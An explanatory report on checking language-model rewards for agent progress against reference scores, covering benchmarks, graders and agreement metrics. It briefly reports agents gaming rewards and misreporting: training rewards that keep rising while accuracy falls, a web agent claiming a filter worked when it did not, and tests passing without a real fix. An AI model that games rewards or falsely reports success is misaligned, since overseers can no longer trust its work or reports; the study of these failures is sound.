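# How accurately do language models score an agent's progress? Checking model-written rewards against reference subtask scores

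## What is a model-written reward, and what is it checked against?

A model-written reward is a score that a language model gives to an agent's work and that a training program uses as a reward. Rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn them. The agent may be a small neural network that steers a figure around a grid, or a language model that types commands. At each step it takes one action and its environment returns an observation. A run, which papers usually call a "trajectory" or "episode", is one complete attempt at the task, from the first observation to success, failure or the step limit. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the total reward over a run.

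Many environments give a reward only when the whole task is finished. A language model can provide rewards earlier, because a program can prompt it at any step to score the agent's progress. That score may be wrong. To measure how often it is wrong, we compare it with a second score that is assumed to be correct, called the reference score or oracle.

### The key-and-door task

In one task, a locked door separates two rooms. The agent starts in the first, where a key lies on the floor. It must pick up the key, unlock the door, enter the second room and reach a goal square. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page documents the version of this task in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds.

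A subtask is an intermediate condition that counts towards the task. This task has four: the agent holds the key, the door is unlocked, the agent is in the second room, and the agent is on the goal square. The reference progress at any step is the share of these conditions that hold at that step. In a run without setbacks, it rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A program can read all four conditions from the game's memory, so computing the reference requires no judgment.

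The score counts only conditions that hold at the current step. An agent that goes back through the door falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and a step that undoes a condition already met in this way is a regression. Dropping the key would be another, but the MiniGrid page lists the drop action as unused, so an experiment on dropped keys needs a modified task. In that task, an agent that drops the key after unlocking the door would lose 0.25 even though it no longer needs the key, and it would score only 0.75 on the goal square.

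Other lists are also sensible. *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) divides the same puzzle into five subgoals, counting the walk to the key and the walk to the door separately. By that list, an agent that has just picked up the key has done two fifths of the work, not a quarter.

The word "oracle" can mislead readers of this literature. Much of the research uses NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game in which the Oracle is a character. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a test bed, places the Oracle at random between dungeon levels five and nine and gives an agent 1,000 points for reaching it. A success rate "on the oracle task" therefore measures dungeon exploration. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) uses "Done-oracle"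 for whatever component decides that a subtask is finished. This component can be an event flag from the environment, a small trained classifier or a language model, and if it is a language model, the "oracle" is what needs checking.

### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 on the goal square and 0 everywhere else. Until the agent reaches the goal by chance, every run totals zero, and the training algorithm has no basis for ranking one run above another. If an untrained agent picks up the key in one run out of ten, unlocks the door in a tenth of those, and reaches the goal in a tenth of those, only one run in a thousand gets a reward. Nine others unlock the door but score zero, the same as runs in which the agent only bumps into walls. Even in the successful run, the single reward does not show which of several hundred actions led to it, a difficulty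 researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Hounwanou and colleagues report that PPO, a standard training algorithm, typically needs around 500,000 steps on a 6-by-6 version of the puzzle. They stopped it at 30,000. Three repetitions gave a success rate of 28%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 65%, so results at that stage depend mostly on luck.

If the agent gets a quarter of a point for each condition it meets, one run in ten receives some reward from the start. But somebody has to write the check for each condition. That is easy for a grid and hard for a web shop or a kitchen, where no variable in memory records that the agent has found the right item. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) names three sources for the extra reward: a person can write it by hand for each task, a program can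 reward novelty, or a language model can supply it from its prior knowledge. In each case, the total reward is the environment's reward plus the extra reward multiplied by a weight.

### What "intrinsic" used to mean

Researchers call such an extra reward "intrinsic", a word that originally had a narrower meaning. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) gave an agent a second module that predicted what the environment would do next, and rewarded the agent when those predictions became more reliable. An earlier design rewarded wrong predictions, which drew the agent towards pure noise because noise is always surprising. Rewarding improvement avoids this, because noise never becomes more predictable. In a world of 100 states, the curious agent's prediction error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

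Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent in a simulated playroom and rewarded it for unexpected changes in light and sound. The reward was τ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent's own learned model assigned to the event and τ is a constant. The agent therefore stopped getting a reward for using a light switch once it could do so reliably. Singh et al. chose events meant to be independent of any particular task. These rewards did not measure progress, so they can't be judged on how accurately they did so.

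The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards was never firm. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis proposed a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour affects evolutionary success. They rejected the obvious definition, that intrinsic rewards arise inside the agent and extrinsic ones outside, because even the reward from food is a signal that the brain generates, and it depends on hunger as well as on the food.

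Because that boundary is loose, the term "intrinsic reward" could be extended to other kinds of reward. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used it for a reward distilled from a language model's judgments about events in NetHack. In their survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe intrinsic rewards as often detached from specific task objectives, but they classify Motif's reward as intrinsic, in a subclass for knowledge-driven rewards.

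Papers from 2026 use "intrinsic" in different ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, apply it to an agent's own estimate of which subtasks it has finished. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) applies it to a model's confidence in its answer, or to the agreement among several of its answers. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, reverse Motif's labels by calling a separate model's progress score "extrinsic" and only the robot policy's certainty about its own actions "intrinsic". *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) keeps the old sense of exploration for its own sake.

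In this report, an intrinsic reward is any reward that does not come from the environment's success signal. Model-written rewards are intrinsic in this sense, but unlike curiosity rewards, they express a model's judgment about the task, which can be wrong.

### The forms of the signal

In a completion judgement, the model judges whether a given subtask is done. Hounwanou and colleagues give a prompt that instructs the model to answer DONE if the subgoal is now satisfied and CONTINUE otherwise. In the key-and-door task, the prompt might include the subgoal "unlock the door" and the state description "You hold the key. The door in front of you is locked." The right answer would be CONTINUE because the door is still locked.

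They prompt the model for a progress score, a single number between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to completing the subgoal, and allow no other output. Given the subgoal "pick up the key" and the state "The key lies two squares ahead", a model might output 0.7. This score covers only one subtask, so it doesn't contradict the reference progress for the whole task, which is 0 at the same moment. Yong and colleagues instead request progress on the whole task from each pair of consecutive camera images, and Zhang and colleagues request one completion score after the run has ended. Before comparing a progress score with a reference, one has to establish which quantity the model was prompted for.

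A step label marks a single step as helpful, neutral or harmful. Some systems use only two values. Zheng and colleagues, for example, have a model mark the game's text messages as helpful or unhelpful. The label describes how a step changes the agent's progress rather than how much of the task is complete. Picking up the key is helpful even though most of the task remains, and walking back out of the second room is harmful even though three conditions held just before. The natural reference for a step label is the difference between two successive reference scores. This reference is crude because it treats every step of the walk towards the key as neutral.

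A model can also compare. It sees two observations and answers which one is better for the task, or that neither is, and a program then fits a reward function *r* to many such preferences. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring *a* to *b* is

e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)).

Adding the same constant to every *r* does not change this probability. The fitted reward therefore has no natural zero, and a value of 0.5 does not mean "half done". We can, however, use the reference to check whether the reward puts states in the right order.

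The last form is the success forecast, a stated probability that the whole task will succeed or has succeeded. The agent in *RetroAgent* gives a simpler version, the single word "success" or "failure" after each run. A forecast and a progress score can differ widely without either being wrong. An agent that has unlocked the door but has only three steps left to cross ten squares has a progress score of 0.5 and no chance of success. The forecast's reference is how the run ended.

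### Who does the grading

The model that gives the score is the grader, and it can stand in three relations to the agent.

The acting agent may grade its own run, which gives a self-score. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the language model that played the game reviews the finished run and scores it. They built two variants. In one, the review prompt includes the true outcome and an earlier run that ended the other way, so the success verdict doesn't test the model's judgment, and the completion score is also influenced by the known outcome. In the other, the model isn't told the outcome, and training rewards it for correct verdicts while it also learns to play. Because this grader changes during training, accuracy measured early on may not hold later.

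A copy of the agent has the same weights but a fresh context. It has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent, but it reads the record of the run without having written the plans in it, so it has no earlier statements of its own to stay consistent with. If the copy is frozen, its standards also stay fixed while the agent learns.

The grader can also be a separate model from the agent. In the robot experiments of Yong and colleagues, the grader is Nova Pro, a model that reads images and text, and the agent is a controller that cannot produce text. Such a grader scores the agent's work from a camera frame or a text caption. If the caption omits that the door is locked, the score will be wrong because of the caption rather than the grader.

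### What the scores are for, and what a mistake costs

Training is the use most vulnerable to errors in the reward, because it reinforces behaviour that scores well even when the score is wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied language models trained on rewards based on their own confidence. At first they kept pace with models trained on true answers, but then their accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Every method of this type showed the same pattern.

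The effect of a single error depends on the formula that turns scores into rewards. Yong and colleagues reward the agent only when its progress score exceeds the highest one so far in the run. In their example, the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and the 0.9 is a hallucination. The agent gets a reward of 0.8 for the mistake, then nothing for real progress until the score passes 0.9. Their remedy is to compare each score with the median of its neighbours and discard isolated peaks, which requires waiting until the run is over. Zhang and colleagues reward the amount, if any, by which the agent's self-score exceeds a baseline, the best average success rate so far on that task. With a baseline of 0.25, a failed run that the agent scores at 0.75 gets a reward of 0.5, while scores of 0.2 and 0 both give no reward. Under this rule, scoring too high does more harm than scoring too low. Other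 designs, such as potential-based shaping, tolerate errors better. Potential-based shaping, which *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, rewards the change in a fixed function of the state, so wrong scores can slow learning but don't change which policies are best.

A second use is choosing among runs: the agent attempts the task several times, and a program keeps the attempt with the highest score. *PRISM* (2026) cites several studies in which step-by-step scores helped when a model spent more computation on producing its answer. An error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but occasional large errors can lead the program to choose a failed run. Suppose a grader gives full marks to one failed run in ten, and fifteen runs out of sixteen have failed. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least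 one failed run gets full marks is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, and the program then cannot tell that run from the successful one.

Scores can also determine when an agent stops or moves on to the next subtask. A false yes ends the run with the work unfinished, or sends the agent to the door without the key. When Yong and colleagues compared graders on a search for a laptop, the model Qwen tended to report completion too early, mostly because it misidentified another object as the laptop. A false no may waste only a few steps, but it can also block every later subtask. In the key-and-door trial of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model wrote the plan, but a keyword matcher decided when each item was done. The plan contained items such as "Turn left to face east again", while the matcher looked for phrases like "unlock the door". It never found a match, so in all three repetitions the agent spent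 every run on the first item of its plan.

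## Where does the reference score come from, and how far can it be trusted?

Few tasks have a reference score as easy to compute as the key-and-door task's. Researchers have built references from test scripts, known solutions, human reviews, repeated play and the verdicts of other language models, and all of these sources produce errors. If a study treats its reference as correct, those errors look like grader mistakes or hide real ones.

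### Completion and value

A reference can measure either of two things. Completion is how much of the task is done now. Value is how likely the agent is to succeed from here. For an agent that is in state *s* and chooses its actions by policy π, the value is

*V*^π(*s*) = P(success | the agent is in *s* and follows π).

Completion and value can differ even when the agent has plenty of steps left. Suppose the first room has a closet whose door locks when it shuts, and the agent's key does not fit the lock. An agent that picks up the key and then shuts itself in the closet has a completion of 0.25, because it holds the key, but a value of 0, because it can't get out. A competent agent at the start of the ordinary puzzle has a completion of 0 and a value close to 1.

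If a grader outputs 0.25 for the agent in the closet, the score matches completion exactly but overestimates value. Unlike completion, value also depends on which agent is acting. An unlocked door adds much more value for an agent that heads straight for the goal than for one that wanders at random.

A run's outcome is a very rough measure of a state's value. If an agent succeeds from some state nine times in ten, a forecast of 0.9 is right even when a run from that state fails.

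### Conditions read from the simulator

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, wrote completion references for nine kinds of task, including household chores, grid worlds, text adventures, web shopping and spreadsheets. For a task with *K* subgoals, their progress rate at step *t* is

*r*ₜ = max over all steps *i* ≤ *t* of (1/*K*) Σₖ *f*(*s*ᵢ, *g*ₖ),

where *f* is 1 if the state *s*ᵢ matches subgoal *g*ₖ and 0 otherwise. A text pattern does the matching. The chore "put a clean egg in microwave" has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the score from 0 to 0.25. For spreadsheets, a program instead measures how similar the current table is to the correct one, so a single edit may move the score only from 0.47 to 0.49.

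This score never falls because it is a maximum. An agent that enters the second room and walks back out keeps its 0.75, although only two of the four conditions still hold. This suits the benchmark's purpose, which was to compare how far different agents got. But it makes the score a poor reference for a step-by-step reward, because a grader that correctly lowers its score to 0.5 when the agent leaves the room will appear to be wrong by 0.25.

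Even when the state is read exactly, someone still has to choose which conditions belong on the list. Ma and colleagues labelled the subgoals by hand and edited about 5% of the problems so that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals. They replaced the subgoals that came with ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, because those were sparse and unevenly weighted. To check the result, four of the researchers rated 60 runs for each of eight tasks on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, without seeing the automatic score. The correlation between their average rating and the progress rate exceeded 0.95 on every task. This is good evidence that the lists are sensible, though the raters had helped to build the benchmark. They also gave each run only one rating, so the check doesn't cover scores partway through a run.

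A model can have a high completion score and a low success rate. On database queries, CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% versus 52.5%) but a lower success rate (13.3% versus 25.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the final "finish" action on tasks with tools. EmbodiedMonitor, a test of how well agents judge their own progress, also takes its reference from state conditions.

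### Scripted checkpoints

For office work, a script can inspect files, websites and messages instead of game memory. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints worth points. One task is to download a database program, build it and start it as a server. The download earns one point, the build earns three because it requires a change that is easy to miss, and the running server earns two. After the download, the agent has a sixth of the credit, whereas equal weighting would give it a third.

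The published score is not the share of points, however. It is

*S* = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In an example from the paper, an agent updates a project plan, notifies its colleagues and downloads some code, then fails to run the code and never writes the report. It earns four of eight points, and its score is 0.25. An agent with seven of eight points would get 0.44. Half of the scale is a bonus for finishing, so a grader that correctly judges a run to be half done will look far too generous beside this score. Anyone who wants a completion reference from these tasks should use the share of points alone. The difference is considerable: the best agent completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 48% of the points on average.

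A task can also have too few checkpoints. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticises this benchmark because its tasks often have fewer than three checkpoints, each worth many points, which obscures where a run failed. Its own tasks have three to five. Writing more checks by hand takes time, and automatically generated checks need to be verified. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) describes this as a dilemma between covering many tasks and keeping every item and score auditable.

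In 51 of the 175 tasks, Xu and colleagues use a language model in these scripts where matching keywords is not enough, for instance to judge whether a report is clear and complete. Three to five contributors reviewed and tested the evaluators, but the paper gives no error rate for them. If a run's final product is sound, the framework awards full credit even when an evaluator misjudges an intermediate step. This protects the final score but not the intermediate scores, which are the ones that matter for a progress reward.

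### Tests, and runs that pass by luck

For programming tasks, the reference score usually comes from a test suite. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changed code passes the project's tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 of these problems and classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

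Their method compares each run with other runs that solved the same problem. A program merges several of these passing runs, always excluding the run being scored, into a branching graph in which each path is a known way to a solution. The program labels each step of the run as exploring, editing, verifying or bookkeeping, and computes a quality score from 0 to 100. The score depends mostly on how much of a known path the run covers and how steadily it moves from exploring to editing to verifying. A passing run counts as lucky if it scores below 47. This cutoff comes from the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot study, so a lucky run is roughly one that passed with a score more typical of failing runs.

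Most of these runs do not show that the tests were wrong. In 42 of them the agent tried one thing after another until something worked, in 19 it made a quick fix and never tested it, and in five it explored far too long. The patch may be good in all these cases. Another 15 were valid but unusual solutions that resembled nothing in the graph, and without them the lucky share falls to 9.4%. The remaining 41 runs, 3.6% of all passes, matter most for a completion reference, because in these the agent made only a partial fix and the tests did not cover the rest. This figure is an estimate, since a program assigned the categories from signals such as low overlap with known solutions, and nobody inspected the patches by hand.

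Tests can pass even when an agent hasn't fixed the bug. Sahoo and colleagues describe two passing runs on the same problem in the Requests library. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex took six steps and wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library. In the other, GPT-4.1 read and searched files for 34 steps without making an edit. Unless the logs are incomplete, the tests pass on the unrepaired code. A grader that gave both runs a low score would be right but would disagree with the reference score.

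These errors affect some agents more than others. The share of passing runs that were lucky ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, and ten problems accounted for 63% of all lucky runs. A test suite may therefore be an adequate reference for one agent but not for another. The graph is also biased. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt it without any runs from the model being evaluated, the scores of seven of the eight models fell by between half a point and four points.

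### Milestones from a known solution

A benchmark that comes with a correct solution allows a cheaper reference: one can check when the agent reaches the places that the solution changed. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, did this for 2,500 runs, covering all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified under five combinations of a model and a coding tool. Their program lists the files that the benchmark's own patch modifies. It then finds the first step at which the agent

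- reads one of these files,
- writes to one of them,
- has written to all of them,
- runs a validation command that passes,
- takes a "justified" action, which means reading or searching a relevant file or running a validation command.

Every milestone except the fourth depends on the list of files. The measurement doesn't use a language model, so anyone can repeat it and get the same result.

These milestones record when an agent reaches a certain step, which is much easier than solving the problem. Under every combination, the agent read a relevant file in at least 97.8% of runs and took a justified action in at least 99.8%, so these two milestones hardly distinguish one run from another. With GPT-5.4 in the tool OpenCode, the agent wrote to all the right files in 82.2% of runs but solved only 64.2% of the problems, so in at least 18% of runs it changed every file that needed changing and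 still failed. A progress reference based on these milestones would put those failed runs near the top of the scale.

The validation milestone has the opposite problem and is probably credited too rarely. It was recorded in only 1.4% to 4.4% of runs, although agents solved between 64% and 78% of the problems. Shu and colleagues report that about 38% of runs contain a recognised validation command near the end. It is unlikely that nearly all of these commands failed, so the rule for detecting a pass probably misses most passes.

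A reference based on one known solution can also miss other valid solutions. An agent that repairs the fault in a different file gets no credit for writing the repair. Shu and colleagues tested a related problem in a separate analysis, which compares a run with a successful run of the same task. When they replaced the successful run with the shortest successful run available, the verdict on whether the agent had worked in the right files changed in 0.69% of comparisons, and the verdict on the stability of its edits changed in 22.1%. One solution is apparently enough to define which files an agent has to work in, but not how it should work. Some robotics researchers take the order of frames in a video as the reference, which assumes that a later frame is always closer to completion.

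### Human labels

People can recognise a solution that no script anticipated. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of human, scripted and model verdicts on web tasks. It covers 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, using 351 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks include shopping, posting on a forum, searching the live web and managing IT tickets. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning in the runs. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. They discussed ambiguous runs until they agreed.

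Lù and colleagues then compared 12 model graders with the experts. They put most weight on precision, the share of a grader's "successful" verdicts that the experts confirmed. They also report recall, the share of runs the experts judged successful that the grader also accepted. Precision ranged from 52.5% to 69.8%, and the most precise grader was GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page. Its recall was 83.1%, but about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed.

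Results varied widely by type of task. The same GPT-4o grader had a precision of 94.6% on simple office tasks in WorkArena and 63.0% on the longer ones in WorkArena++. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 61.5% with the text outline, and 62.1% with both, so more input did not always help. On the other two questions, the better graders found about 95% of the runs in which the agent kept repeating actions, but at most 14.1% of any grader's warnings about side effects were correct.

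The grader reached many of its wrong verdicts by accepting the agent's claims. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the grader repeated the claim. In another, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put it in the cart but didn't buy it, and the grader counted this as a purchase.

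The benchmarks' own scripts made the opposite mistake, rejecting 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful (a recall of 55.9%). Their precision was 83.8%, higher than any model's. One question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly answered Acadia National Park, but it failed because it wrote a full sentence and the script accepted only those three words. The table gives the resulting success rates, in per cent, over all the benchmarks that each agent attempted.

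| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0 | 38.0 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 35.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3 | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

The scripts don't merely lower every figure. They put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead.

Suppose a researcher used only the scripts to check a perfect grader, one that always agrees with the experts. The scripts accept 55.9% of the runs that this grader accepts, so its precision would appear to be 55.9%. Its recall would appear to be 83.8%, and it would seem to accept too many failed runs. This casts doubt on earlier results. Lù and colleagues mention a study in which the best grader reached 80.6% accuracy against the scripts of WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, and some of the remaining 19.4% must come from errors in the scripts.

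Experts can also be wrong. A second person labelled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first about success in 89.3% of cases. If two graders each agree with the experts about 90% of the time, a difference of a few points between them would therefore mean little. Agreement may be lower for single steps, where the reviewer has to judge whether an action helped before knowing its result. AgentProcessBench is a collection of human labels for single steps.

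### Repeated rollouts

None of these references measures value, though a run's outcome is a crude estimate of it. The direct way to estimate value is to restore the environment to a given state, let an agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the estimate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Restoring an earlier state is easy in a grid world but usually impossible on a live website.

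Chance alone makes the estimate noisy. With *n* independent rollouts and a true success probability *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For eight rollouts and *p* = 0.5, that is about 0.18. The rollouts could easily produce anywhere from two to six successes, which would give estimates from 0.25 to 0.75. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 at the same *p* takes 100 rollouts from every state.

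Step labels are less reliable, because they depend on the difference between two noisy estimates. Suppose a good step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the estimate falls in 25% of cases, so the step is wrongly labeled harmful, and stays the same in another 18%. Even a perfect grader would therefore get a mediocre score when measured against these labels.

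The reference score depends on the policy used for the rollouts, however many are run. For the untrained agent that reaches the goal in one run out of a thousand, the value is only 0.01 once it holds the key. Eight rollouts from that point will all fail 92% of the time, giving an estimate of 0. For a competent agent in the same position, the value is near 1. Each value is correct for its own agent, so a reference computed with a strong policy can be badly wrong for the weak agent in training. The correct value for that agent also changes as it improves.

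Rollouts need a check on success at the end, and any errors in that check carry over into the estimate. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and a script marks only 55.9% of successes as successes, as in the web benchmarks. Ignoring any failures that the script accepts, the estimate settles near 0.28 however many rollouts are run.

### A stronger model that has the answer

The last option is to use a language model as the reference and give it information that the grader lacks, such as a correct solution or a detailed marking scheme. The model evaluators in Xu and colleagues' work and in *AgencyBench* (2026) both do this. *AgencyBench* is a benchmark of long tasks in which Claude 4 Sonnet scores work that a script cannot assess, such as the look of a game. Four human experts scored 50 of the tasks from the same marking schemes, and their agreement with the model was 0.93 as measured by kappa, which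 corrects for chance agreement.

That is much better than any grader did in *AgentRewardBench*, plausibly because the grader knew what to look for, though the tasks also differ. The 0.93 applies to finished products. A correct solution helps a grader less in the middle of a run, when the agent may be partway through a different way of reaching the same result.

The greater danger is that the reference and the grader make the same mistakes, which is likely if they are versions of one model or were trained on similar text. Suppose both give yes-or-no verdicts, and the reference is wrong in 10% of cases and the grader in 20%. If their errors are independent, they agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. If the grader makes all of the reference's errors and some of its own, they agree in 90%, although the grader is still only 80% accurate. Distinguishing these two cases requires a sample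 of human labels or state conditions.

### What each reference allows one to claim

An accuracy figure is incomplete without the name of its reference, because what a high level of agreement establishes depends on that reference. A grader's agreement with WebArena's scripts in 80.6% of runs depends on both the grader and the scripts. Calling the grader "80.6% accurate" is a further claim, which Lù and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

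| Reference | What it measures | What high agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator conditions | Completion, by one list of conditions | The grader recognises those conditions; another list might give other scores |
| Checkpoints and tests | Completion or final success, as far as the script can detect it | The grader predicts what the script will accept |
| Milestones from a known solution | Arrival at the places that the solution changed | The grader notices when the agent gets there, whether or not its work is correct |
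| Human labels | The reviewers' answer to a particular question | The grader judges as these reviewers do, within the limits of their own agreement |
| Rollouts | Value for the policy that played them | The grader can forecast that policy's success |
| A stronger model with the answer | That model's opinion | The grader resembles the model; accuracy needs a separate check |

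## How is a yes-or-no judgement of subtask completion scored?

A completion judgement has four possible outcomes. If the subtask is complete according to the reference, a yes from the grader is a true positive (TP) and a no is a false negative (FN). If the subtask is not complete, a yes is a false positive (FP) and a no is a true negative (TN). When each yes triggers a reward, a false positive rewards the agent for a subtask it hasn't completed, and a false negative leaves a completed subtask unrewarded.

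The common measures of accuracy are all calculated from these four counts but can rank the same two graders in opposite orders. A 2024 experiment by Pignatelli and colleagues is a good worked example because they published all four counts for every model they tested.

### The CALM experiment

Credit Assignment with Language Models (CALM) uses a language model to split a task into subtasks and to judge whether a single step completes one of them. Each yes would earn the agent an extra reward. The experiment tested only the judgements and did not train an agent on them.

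The task was a key-and-door puzzle in MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on NetHack that displays rooms as grids of text characters. A random policy produced 256 transitions, each made up of the screen before and after one action. Pignatelli and colleagues balanced the sample so that the agent picks up the key in about a third of the transitions, unlocks the door in another third and does neither in the rest. A human annotator read the same prompts as the models and provided the reference answers, judging that 171 transitions complete a subtask and 85 do not.

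The graders were seven open models small enough to run on one graphics card, including Mixtral, Gemma and two sizes of Llama 3. They were given no examples. In one setting, the prompt listed two subtasks, picking up the key and unlocking the door, while in the other, each model first wrote its own list. Each setting had two versions, one with the full game screen and one with a 9-by-9 crop around the agent.

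These models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to current graders. By September 2026, the best grader that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested on desktop software came within about three points of human reviewers at judging completion. The arithmetic of the old counts still holds, though. With the full game screen, the largest model, Llama 3 70B, produced these:

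| Llama 3 70B | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks given in the prompt | 85 | 3 | 86 | 82 |
| Subtasks chosen by the model | 165 | 66 | 6 | 19 |

With the given list, the model hardly ever answered yes wrongly but missed half of the completions. With its own list, it answered yes to almost everything, including 66 of the 85 transitions in which the agent neither picked up the key nor unlocked the door.

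### The measures and what they count

The table applies the usual formulas to both sets of counts, and to an imaginary grader that answers yes every time.

| Measure | Formula | Given list | Own list | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
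| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

As with the web graders, precision is the share of yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of real completions that get a yes. Specificity is the share of other cases that get a no. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the cases where the right answer is yes and those where it is no, however many there are of each.

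Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ, which here equals accuracy, with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance if each rater answered yes at random at its own observed rate. With the given list, the model answered yes in 34% of cases and the annotator in 67%. By chance, both would answer yes in 0.34 × 0.67 = 23% of cases and no in 0.66 × 0.33 = 22%, so *p*ₑ is 0.45. The observed agreement was 0.65, which gives a kappa of 0.37. With its own list, the model answered yes in 90% of cases. This raises chance agreement to 0.64, so an observed agreement of 0.72 gives a kappa of only 0.23.

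The model therefore scores higher on F1 and accuracy with its own list, but higher on balanced accuracy and kappa with the given list. Pignatelli and colleagues sorted their tables by F1 and concluded that with self-chosen subtasks the Llama models "come close to human performance". But the imaginary grader gets an F1 of 0.80 without looking at the screen, because two thirds of the cases are positive. Only three of the 28 results (seven models in four conditions) beat 0.80, all from models using their own lists.

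This is hard to see in the published tables because they compare the models with a "random" grader that scores 0.33 on every measure. A guess among three classes (key, door, neither) would be right that often, but 0.33 is the wrong baseline for yes-or-no counts, where a coin flip would score an F1 of about 0.57 on this sample.

Always answering yes scores well on F1 because the formula leaves out true negatives. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, where F1 is 0.90 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If we treat "no" as positive in the CALM counts, F1 becomes 0.65 for the given list and 0.35 for the model's own list, which reverses the ranking. Some studies, including Wang and colleagues', report macro-F1,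 the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". For the two lists here, it is 0.65 and 0.58.

Precision can be misleading too, because a grader can raise it by answering yes only in obvious cases, even if it misses many completions. In another test, Pignatelli and colleagues removed the spaces between the characters of the grid, which changes how a language model divides the text into units. Llama 3 70B then found only 15 of the 171 completions on the full screen, but its precision was 1.00 because it made no false positives.

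### Kappa or balanced accuracy?

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against using kappa to choose a grader. Kappa was designed for two raters of equal standing, and they see no reason to correct for chance when one side is known to be right. Kappa also varies with the mix of positive and negative cases. Baygin and colleagues give two tables with the same observed agreement, 0.85, but kappas of 0.70 and 0.32. The second kappa is lower because nearly all the cases in that table are positive.

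The argument depends on a reference without errors, which a simulator can supply but human reviewers and stronger models often cannot. When the reference is itself a fallible opinion, a measure of agreement describes the result more accurately. Kappa and balanced accuracy both have the advantage that a grader that ignores its input gets a fixed score whatever the base rate, 0 for kappa and 0.5 for balanced accuracy.

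Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because of a simple property. Let *x* be the true share of cases that are positive. The share that the grader marks as positive is

*y* = recall × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*).
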